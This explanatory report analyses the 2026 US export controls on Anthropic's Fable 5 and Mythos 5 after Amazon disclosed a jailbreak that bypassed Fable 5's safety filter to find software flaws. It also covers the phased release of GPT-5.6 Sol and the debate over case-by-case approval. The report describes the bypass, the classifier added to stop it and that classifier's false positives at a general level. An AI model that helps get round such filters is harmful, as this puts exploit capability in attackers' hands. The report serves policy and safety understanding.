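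National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes this as the first known use of American export controls against a specific frontier model. Export controls normally govern transfers of sensitive technology. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick extended them to the use of a model, which raised questions about whether he had the power to do so.

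The directive applied only to foreigners, but it became a total ban because Anthropic couldn't tell which users were foreign. Even with perfect identity checks, nationality would have been a poor way to judge which users were dangerous, since a British hospital would have lost access while an American criminal kept it.

On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

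Neither side announced formal conditions for lifting the controls, but Anthropic made several commitments to the government the same day. It would give officials early access to models that materially advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. It would also notify them quickly of significant jailbreaks, provide staff and computing power for joint research, and help develop a voluntary industry standard. *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* (Zafar, 2026) points out that the Commerce Department never explained the controls.

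### GPT-5.6 Sol's limited release

OpenAI announced its GPT-5.6 models on 26 June, the same day that Mythos 5 partly returned. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says that the government had asked the company to start with a small group of trusted partners, whose participation OpenAI had shared with officials. The Next Web (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the government was approving access customer by customer.

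Sol, the strongest of the three models, did not cross OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, it found flaws and some of the building blocks of an attack, but it didn't produce a complete working attack on its own. OpenAI still released Sol in phases instead of making it generally available immediately. One reason it gave was that thresholds can't capture every way people might use a model or combine it with other tools.

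OpenAI also wanted to use the preview to learn whether its safeguards interrupted legitimate work. When a classifier flags a risky answer, the service may pause while a larger model reviews the conversation. Real customers' requests provide better evidence about these interruptions than invented ones, although a small group of approved partners may not be typical of later users.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, evaluated Sol, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer its questions. Quartz (2026) notes that a customer list curated by the government went beyond the voluntary reviews in the June order. OpenAI released Sol publicly on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began.

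| From | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 June | General public | A few vetted partners | Not yet released |
| 12 June | Nobody | Nobody | Not yet released |
| 26 June | Nobody | Approved American organisations | Partners known to the government |
| 1 July | General public | Approved American organisations, with wider access under discussion | Partners known to the government |
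| 9 July | General public | As before | General public |

### Whether weaker models could do the same

Anthropic tested whether other models could find the flaws described in Amazon's report. Many less capable models could, including Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Anthropic also tested eight models on the report's one demonstration of an exploit, and all eight produced it, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model.

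An attacker who wanted those flaws could therefore have found them without Fable 5. The marginal risk from what Amazon had demonstrated was close to zero, so a ban could prevent very little of that harm. Anthropic had its first results by the evening of the directive, when it said it had confirmed that GPT-5.5 and other public models could also find them. Testers can make this kind of comparison without knowing everything a model can do, because they only have to give other models the same task.

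The comparison doesn't show what else an attacker could have done with the same bypass. Anthropic described the flaws it had seen as minor, relatively simple and already known, and a test using only easy flaws can't distinguish a strong model from a weak one. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and the weaker models can find 60 of them, while an unfiltered Fable 5 can find those and 30 more. If the researchers happened to use only flaws from the 60, every model would do equally well, but the bypass might still let an attacker find the other 30.

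To find out, testers would have to try the bypass on code with difficult flaws that the weaker models had already missed. Anthropic's published comparison doesn't include such a test, although the company concluded that the technique exposed no abilities unique to its Mythos models. The comparison also omits costs and success rates. A model that finds a flaw on every attempt is more useful to an attacker than one that finds it once in 50.

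Alex Stamos, a former Facebook security chief who now works at the security start-up Corridor, offers some reassurance in an interview (Hendrix, 2026, *Alex Stamos on Why the US Should Lift Its Fable and Mythos*). He notes that Amazon didn't claim to have got Fable 5 to do what Mythos does best, which is to search a huge program for hours and write complete working attacks. Such searches are expensive. Stamos says the security company Palo Alto Networks reported spending about $1 million to have Mythos examine its code. Anyone who attempted this through a bypass would also leave a long trail in the records that Anthropic keeps for 30 days. But the fact that Amazon didn't claim this is weak evidence that the bypass couldn't go further, since the public accounts don't describe how hard its researchers tried.

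### The added classifier

Katie Moussouris, the founder of Luta Security, reviewed Amazon's report at Anthropic's request. She accepted that attackers could use what Fable 5 had produced, but thought it was vital to defenders because they need a model to repair flaws, explain the repairs and write tests that confirm they work. Kahn (2026) reports in *‘Fix this code’* that Moussouris thought Anthropic could not meaningfully fix the bypass and that any attempt would make the model worse for defence.

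Anthropic still trained the classifier that stops the technique in over 99% of cases, and says that what gets through may lack the detail an attacker would need. The classifier also produces more false positives during routine coding and debugging, as Moussouris had feared.

The 99% figure applies to the specific technique in Amazon's report, so it doesn't show how well the classifier handles a reworded version. Anthropic also gave no false-positive rate, and that rate could matter a great deal to users. If the classifier wrongly flagged an additional 1% of requests, a programmer who sent 200 requests a day would face two more interruptions daily. At 0.01%, it would be one every 50 working days.

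Fable 5 passed the flagged requests to Opus 4.8, one of the models that, in Anthropic's comparison, had found the same flaws. Stamos says Opus 4.8 does such work without objection, so the new classifier did almost nothing to stop an attacker from finding the flaws in Amazon's report. The classifier reduces risk only if the bypass could also have been used to find flaws that Opus 4.8 would miss. The comparison didn't rule that out, so Anthropic had a reason to add the classifier as a precaution, but the classifier's catch rate doesn't measure how much harm it prevents.

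### The government's reasons

Officials had reason to worry about what Fable 5 could do without its filter. Anthropic had reserved Mythos 5 for vetted partners, and an extensive enough bypass of the filter would have given the public much the same model. On 12 June, officials had evidence of one bypass and warnings from several companies, but they couldn't be sure how extensive the bypass was. A short halt would have limited the harm if the bypass had turned out to be serious.

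David Sacks, a White House AI adviser, gave the fullest public account. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) reports his claim that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the bypass or withdraw the model. Sacks said that Amodei refused and that the administration then reluctantly imposed the controls. Another source told Axios that the government would not have acted if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or paused access instead of dismissing the problem as isolated.

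Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the response, largely because attackers might use Mythos against the global financial system, according to Fortune (2026). Unnamed sources told Semafor that the government suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the bypass. Semafor could not establish what evidence the government had, and Anthropic said the White House had not raised the matter with the company.

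These reasons support a pause of a few days better than one of two and a half weeks. They also don't fully explain why the directive covered Mythos 5, whose users already faced fewer safeguards and so had little to gain from bypassing Fable 5's filter. Worry about foreign access to Mythos itself would explain it, but the government has published no evidence on that either.

An administration official told Axios that other companies' models posed no comparable threat because they did not surpass the bar set by Mythos. One test result casts some doubt on this claim. On 22 June OpenAI updated GPT-5.5-Cyber, its more permissive model for security work. Axios' *White House quiet on OpenAI's Mythos-like model* (2026) reports that the update scored 85.6% and Mythos 5 scored 83.8% on CyberGym, which measures whether an agent can reproduce known software flaws. The two models may still differ on long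 attacks, which CyberGym doesn't measure. If the official's bar was a test score, the government has never said which test or what score.

The day after GPT-5.6 Sol's public release, Fortune reported that the UK AI Security Institute thought the model likely had weaknesses similar to the one behind the Fable 5 controls. Forkast reports, at second hand, that the institute's findings suggest Sol's jailbreaks may be more severe. Yet the government allowed Sol's release. This difference in treatment makes it hard to infer a consistent technical standard from the two decisions. It doesn't prove favouritism, because officials may have learned from the first case, and CAISI had tested Sol by then.

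### Objections to approval case by case

Stamos organised an open letter, signed by nearly 150 security leaders, asking the government to lift the controls. The signatories agreed that Mythos-class models are good at finding and exploiting flaws, but disputed that they are unique in this. In Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026), Stamos warns of a precedent against using American models for defensive research.

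His more lasting objection is that nobody had written the standard down. He contrasts the directive with the Federal Aviation Administration's grounding of a Boeing plane, where Boeing knows which rules apply and what it must repair. Anthropic, he says, had no idea what would get its models back online. He expects customers to respond by keeping an open-weight model as a backup, which would move some use to models without a provider's filters or monitoring.

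Stamos goes too far when he says there was no possible national security argument for the directive. He thinks Mythos is probably the best model available for finding flaws, and the weaker models' success on Amazon's examples doesn't show that they could match Mythos on harder ones. His complaint about the missing standard would still be valid even if the bypass had been dangerous.

Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that the directive could discourage AI companies from being open with the government about their models. If reporting one narrow jailbreak can get a product taken off the market, companies have a reason to look less hard for jailbreaks or not report the ones they find. Evaluations can replace broad restrictions only if people keep looking for such problems and reporting them.

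OpenAI cooperated with the government but wrote that this kind of access process should not become "the long-term default", because it keeps the best tools from users, businesses, defenders and partners abroad. It accepted the limited preview as the quickest way to a wider release while it worked with the administration on a repeatable process. OpenAI has a commercial interest in faster releases, but Stamos and his co-signatories made the same point about defenders.

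### Why the controls ended

Testing and negotiation took place at the same time, from 12 to 30 June, so it is hard to tell which ended the ban. Anthropic's senior technical staff travelled to Washington that first weekend. Over the next two weeks the company reviewed the evidence with the government and Amazon, trained the new classifier and prepared its commitments. In a statement quoted in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (Gokkoyun, 2026), Lutnick credited work with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5" but did not say what the analysis found.

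CAISI tested the safeguards from before and after the change, and Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers found both "extraordinarily strong". If that is accurate, the government testers already considered the original filter good, and the new classifier can't have been the main reason the model became acceptable. But the public has only Anthropic's summary of CAISI's conclusions. The comparison with weaker models also came from Anthropic, which had the most to gain from a reassuring result. Outsiders could repeat that comparison if they had Amazon's report and the prompts.

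The government and Anthropic were already in conflict. Earlier in the year, the government had designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" for Pentagon contractors after the company declined terms that would have allowed its models to be used for all lawful purposes. Anthropic was contesting the designation in court. Sacks denied that this dispute was connected to the export controls. However, Kahn cites a single unnamed source who told Axios that Anthropic may have helped bring about the controls by choosing a reviewer, Moussouris, whom the administration regarded as a political opponent. If the source is right, the decision to impose them was based partly on something other than the model's capabilities.

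The government stayed involved after June. Its reported September policy was to test new frontier models before the UK AI Security Institute could, and it also helped vet users for Anthropic's least restricted cyber tier. Anthropic had argued in its June statement that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but only through a transparent process that Congress had written into law. To answer Stamos's objection, the law that Amodei called for in November would have to let a developer know which test its model had failed and what would allow sales to resume.
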